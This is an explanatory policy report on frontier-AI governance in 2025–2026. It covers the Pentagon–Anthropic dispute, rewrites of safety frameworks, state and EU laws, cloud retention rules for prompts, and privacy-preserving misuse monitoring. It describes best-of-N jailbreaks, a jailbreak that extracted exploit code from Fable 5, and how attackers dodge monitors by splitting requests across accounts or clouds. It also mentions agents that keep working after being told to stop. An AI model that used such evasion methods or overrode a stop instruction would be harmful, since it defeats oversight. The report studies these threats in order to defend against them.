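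If the Pentagon had simply ended the contract, it would have kept control over military operations and Anthropic would have kept its restrictions, as each was entitled to do. Amodei had offered to help with the transition, and even Lin, who ruled against the government, said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The Pentagon also had a fair reason to look beyond its own contract, since a contractor could build Claude into a weapons system and later find that Anthropic's terms forbade its use there. The Pentagon could instead have required contractors to show that every component of a system allowed the uses the military planned. That would have covered any supplier's restrictions without declaring one American company a threat to national security.

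Anthropic's position also had a weakness, because the company could not detect violations of the two contract terms it was defending. The terms were still useful, since government lawyers and contractors usually try to follow contracts, and an employee who saw a breach could report it. But Anthropic would have protected Americans better by also asking for an independent check.

The appeals court's ruling could discourage other developers from insisting on limits. FASCSA has traditionally been a tool against hostile or compromised suppliers, but the decision may allow agencies to use it against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's aims, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. A developer's safety framework may require trained refusals or classifiers to stop a model from helping with biological weapons. If the Pentagon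 wanted those safeguards removed for defensive research, a developer that refused could now lose both that contract and its sales to every other company doing defence work.

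## Frameworks are rewritten and laws arrive, 2025–2026

On February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, Anthropic replaced its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with version 3.0. The new version has no specific rule for models that run on partners' platforms, and Anthropic did not restore one in the four revisions it made by July. Meanwhile, the EU and California began requiring the largest developers to manage catastrophic risks, and New York passed a similar law. These laws put most of their duties on the company that trained the model, even when another company runs it and sees how people use it.

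### The rule for partners' platforms disappears

In version 2.0, Anthropic (2024) applied its documentation rule for partners' platforms both to preventing misuse and to protecting an ASL-3 model's weights from theft. The table compares versions 2.0 to 2.2 with version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026.

| | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse on a partner's platform | Document how the model meets the ASL-3 criteria | No specific rule |
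| Protecting weights on a partner's platform | Document how the model meets the ASL-3 criteria | No specific rule |
| Fine-tuning services | Filter the data and test the finished model | No specific rule |
| Major deployment contracts | The Responsible Scaling Officer reviews them | The Responsible Scaling Officer reviews them |
| Regular public reports on risk | None required | Every three to six months |

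The old promise may still apply indirectly. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it will "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. In 2025 it claimed that those protections worked in all environments, so a reader could reasonably take the new promise to cover Bedrock. Anthropic says the protections include classifiers, access controls, red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence, but it does not mention offline monitoring, the safeguard that hosts had made hardest to provide.

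Anthropic also recommends an industry-wide standard, under which a developer should make a strong argument that its "product surfaces" will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Bedrock is presumably one of those surfaces. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for known chemical and biological weapons, but says it cannot guarantee that it will.

The policy still has no threshold for cyberattacks, so requests to find exploitable flaws in network software still fall largely under Anthropic's usage policy. The omission is surprising, because cyber abilities were the main concern about the company's newest models.

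### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic's main documented reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. New ways of selling Claude were not among its documented reasons.

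Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build. It also found that specific lists of controls for future models were too rigid.

The four later revisions covered topics such as the threshold for automated AI research, outside reviewers and redactions, and Anthropic did not mention hosts when explaining those either. The partner rule probably disappeared because Anthropic removed the whole list of ASL-3 criteria, which included it. The timing of the Pentagon's ultimatum looks like a coincidence, since a comprehensive rewrite takes longer than a day and the two disputes over usage terms had nothing to do with capability thresholds.

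Like the 2024 switch to results-based criteria, the flexible approach has advantages. But the partner rule made Anthropic consider each platform separately, whereas someone writing a general argument that Claude is safe can more easily overlook the places where it runs with fewer safeguards.

### What the Risk Reports cover

Anthropic now has to publish Risk Reports, which describe its models' risks and safeguards and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It published the first, *Risk Report* (2026), in February and the second in August.

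Under version 3.4, a report must cover "all publicly deployed models", including the versions of Claude that any business can buy through Bedrock. Anthropic must describe each model's safeguards and how effective they are, but not separately for each platform. A report could therefore describe the safeguards on Anthropic's own API in detail and those on Bedrock in one sentence.

Claude Gov is harder to classify. It is not sold to the public, but it is not an internal model either, because Anthropic delivers it to a customer. Read literally, the policy could let Anthropic leave it out of every Risk Report. The policy mentions governments in connection with a different danger, that an AI system might carry out sabotage where people rely on it heavily. Anthropic wrote that this may apply to governments "down the line". The military was already using Claude on classified networks by then, though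 perhaps with less autonomy than Anthropic had in mind.

Anthropic can also redact a report to comply with national security restrictions or contracts with other companies. Those are the most likely reasons to withhold details about the Pentagon or Amazon. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and at least 200 employees must receive the full report. Outside reviewers would see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. But Anthropic has to commission an outside review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold.

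The August report shows how a company can overlook a place where its models run. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the document, describes what happened with vendors whose workers rate Claude's answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, all of these vendors' traffic ran without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors, had around 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged.

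Anthropic had not included these platforms in its February assessment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company admitted that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" and raised its estimate of the February risk from very low to low.

In a second failure involving the same kind of vendor, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key that gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this in April from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes.

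Anthropic could investigate the missing classifiers because it had kept transcripts. It used another model to search them. The model flagged 62 transcripts that did not come from authorised red-teaming, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse. If the same failure had occurred on the early version of Bedrock, Anthropic would have had no transcripts to search.

These incidents show that Anthropic needs a complete list of the places where its models run, whatever form its policy takes. They do not prove that the old partner rule would have worked better, because the classifier gap opened the same month Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards, while version 2.2 was in force, and lasted nine months before the rewrite.

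The August report also bears on the security rule that disappeared. ai.rud.is says Anthropic expects protecting weights to become harder as new computing capacity comes online at providers with "uneven security maturity". It lists ten controls against theft, but the caveats on six of them are redacted. Readers can't tell which six, or whether any of the caveats concern a particular cloud company.

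### The April 2026 study of data retention

Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for improving safety. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic says falling short of these goals would "reflect poorly" on the company but does not treat them as hard commitments.

One goal was to write an internal report on how Anthropic could improve its safeguards by changing how long it kept data. Anthropic announced on April 2, 2026, that it had completed the report, but it did not publish the findings or say whether the report covered cloud platforms.

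About two months after the announcement, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for its most capable models on every platform. The study probably influenced that decision, and its existence suggests that Anthropic had been considering longer retention before it released those models. But without the findings, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic compared 30 days with shorter periods, or how much additional misuse it expected to catch.

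The study also shows the limits of grading goals in public, since Anthropic could truthfully mark this goal as achieved once it had written the report, whether or not the recommendations were good.

### Hosts' frameworks mostly cover their own models

If Anthropic no longer has a specific rule for Bedrock, a host's framework could apply instead, but the big cloud companies wrote their frameworks mainly for models they develop themselves.

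Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, first published in February 2025 and revised a year later, says the most about other companies' models. Microsoft tests its most advanced models for early signs of dangerous abilities and, if it finds any, investigates further and rates the risk as low, medium, high or critical. It promises not to deploy a model until safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium. Unlike Anthropic's policy, the framework includes thresholds for cyberattacks. A model is high-risk if, for example, it gives someone with low or medium skill meaningful help with highly destructive attacks.

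Microsoft applies this process to another company's model only if Microsoft fine-tunes it using more than a third as much computing power as the original training. If Microsoft does not know the original amount, it uses a threshold of one-third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Selling an unmodified OpenAI model on Azure does not trigger the process, and neither does an ordinary customer's fine-tuning job. Azure's checks on training data and finished models come from its product rules.

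Microsoft may have to repeat its detailed assessment of a covered model after a material change, and it gives the ability to fine-tune the model as an example of such a change. This is sensible, because offering fine-tuning changes what an attacker can do even if the model stays the same. Microsoft could apply the same rule to OpenAI's models without repeating all of OpenAI's tests.

Microsoft says it revised its framework in 2026 in response to the EU's Code of Practice and the California and New York laws, aligning the framework's scope with regulation and adding the definition of substantial fine-tuning. There is no sign that selling other developers' models prompted either change.

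Amazon's 2025 framework likewise covers frontier models that Amazon develops, and Google DeepMind's covers Google's. Both companies also sold Claude, but neither promised to assess it under its own framework for that reason. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision mainly added material about harmful manipulation and models that might resist human control, not new ways of selling models. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers OpenAI's models. Sales through Azure were already well established by then, and OpenAI did not cite them as a reason for the revision.

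Claude on Bedrock is therefore subject to Anthropic's framework, which has no specific rule for hosts, and not to Amazon's, which has rules for a company that runs models.

### What the laws require

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. Since August 2025, providers of new models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

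A provider has further duties if its model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties still apply when customers reach the model through a cloud company. But the Act does not explicitly require the provider to see customers' prompts, or a host to store them.

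The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed it. For the most capable models, signatories write a safety framework and report on each model to the EU's AI Office. They also agree to make it easier for users and companies that build on a model to report serious incidents. These reports could help a developer learn about misuse on a host's platform, if somebody there notices it.

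A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, this generally happens if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find that figure, it can use a third of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations as the threshold for a model with systemic risk. Microsoft later adopted the same calculation.

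California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model, and puts its strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

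New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators revised it to follow California's law closely, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Under both state laws, the deadline for reporting an incident depends on when the developer learns of it. If a host keeps no prompts and notices nothing, the developer may have nothing to report. The incident must also be very serious. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The stolen-key attacks that Anthropic described in September 2026 would almost certainly fall below that threshold.

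SB 53 could still make promises about hosts more reliable, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. But the risk of a fine also gives developers a reason to make fewer specific promises. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so California would not necessarily enforce a promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

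### A bank fine-tunes a model on Azure

Suppose a European bank with branches in California and New York fine-tunes an OpenAI model on Azure to answer customers' questions. Assume the original model is large enough for all three laws to apply. The bank has 10,000 examples of about 1,000 tokens each and trains on them three times, for a total of 30 million tokens. A common estimate of the computing power needed is:

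training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, the job takes about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. The bank would need about 185,000 times as much training to reach the EU's default threshold of 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and even more to reach California's. The bank's revenue is probably above $500 million, but that does not make it a frontier developer.

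| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, which trained the model | Documentation, risk assessment, security and incident reports | Published framework, model report and incident reports | Published framework and incident reports |
| Microsoft, which runs it | Probably no provider duties for OpenAI's model | No developer duties for OpenAI's model | No developer duties for OpenAI's model |
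| The bank, which fine-tunes it | No provider duties for the model, but some for the chatbot | No developer duties | No developer duties |

In the EU, the bank has to make sure customers know they are talking to an AI system. If it used the model to judge whether people qualify for loans, it would also have to meet the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but those do not apply until December 2027. Microsoft and the bank must also follow other laws, such as those on data protection and banking, but these were not written to stop a model from helping with a cyberattack.

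Suppose the training accidentally weakens the model's refusals. The bank knows what data it used, Microsoft can test the finished copy and read flagged prompts, and OpenAI sees none of this. OpenAI still has most of the legal duties. It must consider how people could misuse its model, probably including through a fine-tuning service it has allowed Microsoft to offer, but it must rely on Microsoft to learn what happened to this copy.

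The compute threshold is a reasonable way to protect small companies from duties they could not meet. A bank has no expertise in biological weapons, and a small fine-tuning job is unlikely to make a model much more capable. But compute is a poor measure of lost safeguards, since even a fine-tuning job that uses very little compute can remove most of a model's refusals. Regulators could close much of this gap by requiring whoever runs a fine-tuning service to test the fine-tuned models, however little compute the customer used.

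### Military and intelligence use

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, such as a system built only for a defence ministry. A general-purpose model is still covered if an army also uses it, so Anthropic has duties under the Act for the versions of Claude it sells to European businesses. The Act has little reach over a classified American network.

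California's exemption is narrower. SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. A developer that sells to the Pentagon still has to publish a framework, but the framework does not have to cover the risks of lawful military operations. New York's Act probably has a similar effect because it closely follows California's law.

SB 53's coverage of a military use can therefore depend on whether that use is lawful, the same limit that the Pentagon wanted in its contracts. If the Pentagon used Claude for a form of surveillance that Congress had never considered, California's law would probably not require Anthropic to assess the danger. Anthropic could still assess it voluntarily in a Risk Report, but its policy does not clearly require these reports to cover Claude Gov.

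## Anthropic requires 30-day retention on every platform, June–August 2026

The new laws largely left companies to decide whether to store customers' prompts for safety monitoring. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic made storage a condition of using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, wherever customers bought them. Three days later, a US government order led Anthropic to pull both models from every platform for almost three weeks.

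### Rules that follow the model

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that redirect risky cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to approved partners.

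Anthropic called both models Covered Models, its label for models whose abilities, for example in software engineering or cybersecurity, are a substantial step up from those of earlier models and "create elevated risk if misused". Anthropic wrote that such models cross "capability thresholds" but did not specify the thresholds on the page. It later added new versions of Fable and Mythos on August 31 and November 9, bringing the list to six.

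The policy requires prompts and answers to be stored for at least 30 days, and automated systems check them for harmful content. Anthropic wrote that the rules "follow the model" onto Amazon Bedrock, Google's cloud and Microsoft Foundry. They partly replaced the rule for partners' platforms that Anthropic dropped from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. But Anthropic put the new rules on a support page, which it can change more easily than the Responsible Scaling Policy.

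Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule affected businesses with zero data retention (ZDR), including those that had negotiated it in a contract. They could keep ZDR for older Claude models but not for these two.

Anthropic could keep text longer than 30 days for a safety investigation or to meet a legal obligation, and could keep flagged material for up to two years, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*.

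### Opting in on Bedrock

Bedrock customers had to change a setting before they could use either model. The table shows the main options in the June version of AWS's *Data retention*.

| Setting | What happened to prompts and answers | Could the customer use Fable 5? |
|---|---|---|
| `none` | AWS stored nothing and shared nothing | No |
| `default` | AWS might store text, depending on the model, but did not share it | No |
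| `provider_data_share` | AWS could store text and share it with the developer, if the model required this | Yes |

Customers could choose `provider_data_share` for a whole account or for one project. At launch they had to send AWS a command to turn it on, because the web console had no button for it. Even with it on, AWS shared text only from models that required it.

Since 2023, AWS had promised that customers' data would never go to outside developers, but its launch post warned them that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". According to Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*, Anthropic said that text from Bedrock stayed in the customer's AWS environment. Securosis suggested that AWS's warning and Anthropic's statement could both be true if Amazon stored the text and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there.

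It is unclear whether Anthropic ever received any text this way. AWS later replaced the arrangement with a setting called `aws_review`, under which Amazon does the human review.

The June design also had a small gap. If a classifier declined a Fable 5 request and Opus 4.8 answered it instead, that answer followed the rules for Opus 4.8 and did not go to Anthropic. Anthropic could therefore have seen a suspicious prompt but not the answer the customer received. Opus 4.8 is less capable, which limits the danger, but these are the requests most worth following up.

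AWS also told customers who needed ZDR that they could ask for an exception, which it would consider with the developer for each account and model. Anthropic's page said only that ZDR was not available.

### What fifty requests can reveal

Anthropic gave examples of attacks that show up only across many requests. One was best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Others were state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, in which the attacker uses the model for many separate steps.

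OpenAI made a similar point in August. In an example from Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A security professional might ask either question, but together they look more like preparation for a break-in.

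An invented example shows how much linking requests can help. Suppose one user in 100,000 is a misuser, and each request in a series is 1.3 times as likely to come from a misuser as from an honest user. Suppose also that the requests are independent: once we know which kind of user is sending them, one request tells us nothing about the next. After *n* requests, the odds that the user is a misuser are:

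odds = (1 ÷ 99,999) × 1.3<sup>*n*</sup>

To turn odds into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds.

| Linked requests | How much the evidence multiplies the odds | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.0013% |
| 10 | 13.8 | 0.014% |
| 30 | 2,620 | 2.6% |
| 40 | 36,119 | 27% |
| 50 | 497,929 | 83% |

After ten requests, the probability that the user is dishonest is too low to justify investigating. Fifty requests raise it to about 83%, which is high enough. About one in six users at that level would still be honest, so someone should check before closing an account.

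If the misuser splits the same fifty requests across five accounts and nobody links the accounts, each has only ten requests and a probability of about 0.014%. A host might link them through a shared payment method or IP address, but not if some are on another company's cloud. The proxy services that resold Claude had spread their traffic this way. This is a good reason to let the developer combine information from several hosts, although it might need only scores and account identifiers, not the full text.

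The independence assumption often fails. An honest security tester who asks one question about a flaw will probably ask many more about it. If the fifty requests come in ten groups of five, and only the first in each group provides new evidence, the probability stays at 0.014%. A system that counted all fifty separately would report 83% and could cut off an innocent customer.

A monitor that treats requests as independent can also miss an attack. Houze's two questions are more suspicious together than either is alone, and best-of-N jailbreaking is recognisable mainly because its prompts are so similar.

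These failures are a better argument for storing text than the simple calculation. If requests were independent, a host could keep a running score for each account and delete every prompt immediately. But software usually needs the text, or a detailed summary of it, to judge how requests fit together. Stored text also lets a developer search earlier traffic for a newly discovered jailbreak and check whether an alarm was false.

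None of this shows that 30 days is the right period. In the invented example, an attacker sending two requests a day would reach fifty within the window, but one sending a single request a day would reach only thirty, for a probability of 2.6%. A longer window would catch more of the attackers who work slowly, but it would also expose more text from honest customers.

### Customers' objections

Many customers had chosen Bedrock because it kept their prompts away from the developer. Chris Farris, the cloud security researcher who wrote the Securosis critique, was right that a company using Fable 5 now had to trust Anthropic as well as Amazon. But he exaggerated when he said that without this separation Bedrock was "first-party Anthropic, but with fewer features", since Bedrock still had Amazon's access controls and offered other developers' models under the old terms.

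Anthropic replied that it would use the text only for safety, not to train new Claude models. In its first explanation of the policy, copied in lebovic's post *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, it promised that employees could read a conversation only if it was flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers would use software that prevented them from copying or exporting text, and a log they could not alter would record each time they opened a conversation. The explanation also included praise from the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe, but endorsements chosen by a vendor are weak evidence of what customers in general thought.

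These controls reduce the risk of a leak, but they do not restore the host's neutrality. Anthropic also later loosened some of the wording. The current version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives flagged "potential harm" only as an example of what can lead to human review, and it no longer promises to restrict copying and exporting. The software may still have that restriction, but customers can no longer cite this article for it.

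Data-protection rules meant that European companies had to add Anthropic to the list of firms that process their data, amend contracts and reconsider their legal basis for each use. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* quotes a Reddit comment in which a German practitioner called Anthropic's requirement a "deal breaker". Another commenter's company handled health data. US health-privacy law requires a contract called a business associate agreement before a vendor handles patient records, and the company had one with AWS but not with Anthropic.

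Anthropic pointed to its data processing terms, promised to notify customers of breaches and let eligible organisations use their own encryption keys. Customers could also keep using older models without having their data stored. Its June page on Covered Models did not mention business associate agreements, but by November it directed customers that had signed one with Anthropic to a list of permitted configurations. This guidance did not necessarily help a hospital whose only agreement was with Amazon.

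Farris also worried about the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. The law already applied to data stored on Bedrock, because Amazon is an American company too. But Bedrock had previously stored none of these customers' Claude prompts, so Amazon had none to hand over. Encrypting the stored prompts with a customer's own key might help, but only if Anthropic could not decrypt them without the customer's cooperation, and Anthropic's safety systems had to be able to read them.

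Forrester went further and noted that the 30-day period lined up with a White House executive order on sharing frontier models with the government before release. This is weak evidence of a connection because the order concerned access to models, not customers' prompts, and Anthropic had already proposed 30 days of storage in its 2023 safety framework.

The lack of notice was the easiest problem to avoid. AWS released the sharing command at the same time as the models. According to Farris, anyone with a suitable access key could opt in a whole account before the security team knew the feature existed. The commands were also recorded separately from ordinary Bedrock activity, in a log that many companies' monitoring tools would not cover. AWS had documented a way to block sharing across an organisation but did not draw attention to it in the launch post.

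Anthropic in effect answered that customers who kept using older models did not have to do anything. AWS stressed that Fable 5 would not work until a customer opted in. These replies addressed the fear that sharing would begin automatically, but not the risk that an employee would turn it on without permission. Anthropic and AWS could easily have given a week's warning, which would have let security teams block the command first.

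Some customers limited their use of Fable 5 or avoided it. Microsoft restricted its employees' access while its lawyers reviewed the rule, Reuters reported on June 10, citing The Verge. Microsoft's own Azure OpenAI service stored prompts by default, so its concern was apparently that confidential information would end up with another company, possibly a competitor. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, health-care providers and law firms were also unable to adopt the models.

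Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) conceded that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers", but said it let the company study jailbreaks and limit their harm. The admission makes Anthropic's stated motive more believable, because a company preparing to go public had little commercial reason to turn away banks. It does not show how many attacks the policy would stop.

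### The June 12 shutdown

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone and asked AWS to revoke all users' access on Bedrock.

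According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code.

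If those tests were sound, the report was a poor reason to withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic ran the tests itself while trying to get Fable 5 back on sale, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the tests.

The government approved the return of Mythos 5 for some US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms during routine coding. The government may have accepted Anthropic's argument that the jailbreak was minor, or it may have wanted the new classifier in place first.

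Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1. Anthropic said it would re-enable the model on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible". GovConWire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reported that the restoration announced that day included cloud services, so any delay on the hosts was probably short. Anthropic did not publish the date each host installed the new classifier.

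The shutdown shows that a developer can get a model removed from the big commercial clouds quickly, at least when the government orders it. Anthropic could not do the same with the copy of Claude Gov on the Pentagon's classified network. On Bedrock, it depended on Amazon, which had good reason to cooperate because continuing to serve the models could have exposed it to legal trouble. We know less about what a host would do if it disagreed with a developer's own decision to withdraw a profitable model for safety reasons.

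Withdrawing a model is also a crude way to stop misuse by one customer. Storing and linking requests could help identify the account to suspend instead.

However, the June episode does not show that retention works, because the jailbreak was found by researchers rather than through a search of stored traffic. Anthropic could have searched the three days of traffic it was entitled to keep to see whether anyone else had used the technique, but it did not report doing so in either of its posts about the shutdown.

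InfoQ advised companies that had enabled `provider_data_share` for a whole account to restore their old setting, since their permission to share data could remain in place after the shutdown.

Anthropic kept the retention rule when the models returned, and in August it was still telling Axios that storage was necessary for security. By then it was also working with more than 100 customers on a system that would store the text in infrastructure the customers controlled, according to a post by staff member Sholto Douglas that The Stack reported.

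## Monitoring without the developer reading the data, August–December 2026

Anthropic predicted in its August risk report that 30-day retention would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", according to Axios. OpenAI did not follow, and on August 19, about a week after that report, it previewed a system meant to let businesses keep zero data retention (ZDR) while using its most capable models. Anthropic announced its own alternative on September 1.

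Both companies still wanted software to compare a customer's requests over time, which required someone to store the text. They proposed to do this without letting their own employees read the text. Amazon made a different compromise on Bedrock, where its employees can read some stored prompts but Anthropic's cannot.

### OpenAI receives an alert but not the text

OpenAI already ran automated checks on ZDR customers' requests, one at a time. Its new system, Private Safety Processing, extends the checks to groups of related requests. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it works like this:

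1. The customer's prompts and answers stay in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the text itself, encrypted with the customer's keys.
2. Software looks for patterns across related requests, such as repeated attempts to get past safeguards.
3. If the software finds a serious risk, the customer gets a full alert. OpenAI gets only the category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.
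4. The customer investigates using its own records. It can appeal, and it can share the text with OpenAI but does not have to.

OpenAI also hopes to catch AI agents that exceed their authority, for example by continuing to work after a user tells them to stop. The one exception to the privacy rule is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review.

By late November, OpenAI's guide to data controls listed three arrangements for customers the company had already approved for zero data retention (ZDR) or a similar exemption.

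| Arrangement | Where the text is | Can OpenAI's staff read it? |
|---|---|---|
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | No |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI's systems, encrypted | Only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep text that its classifiers flag | Yes, if flagged |

OpenAI can impose the second or third arrangement on a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. It can impose Safety Retention only if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Customers therefore have less certainty than the August announcement suggested, but OpenAI has a way to read the evidence when an alert is not enough.

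Under Private Retention, OpenAI may store flagged text and a sample of other requests. Sampling exposes less of the customer's data, but it makes attacks split across many requests harder to detect. In an invented example from June's retention debate, fifty linked requests raised the probability of misuse to 83%. If OpenAI kept one harmless-looking request in ten, it would have about five of the fifty, and the probability based on those five would be only 0.004%.

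It is also unclear who holds the encryption keys under Private Retention. In August, OpenAI promised that customers would control the keys for text on its servers. The November guide mentions encryption but not who controls the keys, and refers readers to an appendix of OpenAI's technical white paper.

None of the three arrangements covers OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI keeps a customer's fine-tuning data until the customer deletes it.

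### What a customer's key protects

Holding the key does not stop a developer's software from reading the text. The software has to read it to look for misuse.

OpenAI explains the usual method in its guide to Enterprise Key Management, a separate product. One key encrypts the data. A second, the master key, encrypts the first and never leaves the customer's cloud service. When OpenAI's software needs the data, it asks that service to unlock the first key, using a limited permission the customer has granted. Anthropic offers something similar for Claude, and the customer's cloud service logs every use of the key, according to Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?*

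The customer can therefore see when the developer uses the key and can withdraw permission. But it still has to trust that the developer's software sends only a narrow alert and does not save a copy of the text elsewhere.

Hardware could reduce the need for trust. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses confidential computing, which isolates data from the people who operate a machine, and remote attestation, which proves what software the machine is running. A customer's cloud service could then release a key only to software the customer had approved.

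Tetali lists software updates among the difficulties. Each update changes the software the customer approved, so a customer who wanted to inspect every version could delay the fix for a new jailbreak. OpenAI did not mention either technique when it announced Private Safety Processing.

### Anthropic sends its alerts to the customer

Anthropic's system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), stores prompts and answers in the customer's account at Amazon, Microsoft or Google, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of recent traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials.

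When the software flags something, the alert goes to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Anthropic says none of its employees need to review the text. Many of the companies it consulted already had people trained and cleared to read privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and wanted those people to do the reviewing.

The customer can choose any combination of its own storage, its own keys and fully automated review. Anthropic doesn't charge for these options, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

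Anthropic did not state the length of the window in its announcement, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. The Stack reported that customers could store the data under their own retention policies. In the announcement, Anthropic promises customers control over storage, keys, access and audit logs, but does not explicitly say they can choose how long to keep the text. If they can, a bank could delete everything after three days, leaving Anthropic's software very little to compare.

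Anthropic also does not mention receiving even a limited alert. Before EFS appeared, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI was content to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. Under EFS as announced, both the alert and the case appear to stay with the customer.

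### Amazon keeps the text and reviews it

Amazon's `aws_review` setting gives the customer less control, because Amazon stores the Fable traffic itself and its own employees do any human review.

AWS describes the employees' access in two ways. Under its November 4 rules on abuse detection, people may review only traffic that classifiers have flagged. In its data retention guide from later that month, AWS writes that it may review Fable text "on any request". That phrase may mean only that a classifier could flag any request, but a customer with confidential data should ask which rule applies.

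Bedrock has four retention modes, in this order:

`none` < `default` < `aws_review` < `provider_data_share`

Each model has a minimum mode, and a customer can use the model only if its own mode is at least that high. Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 need `aws_review`. The customer can choose a mode for a project, for its whole account, or both. A fifth value, `inherit`, leaves the choice to the next level:

effective mode = first value that is not `inherit` (project → account → model default)

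The table works through the rule for an ordinary customer who wants to use Fable 5.

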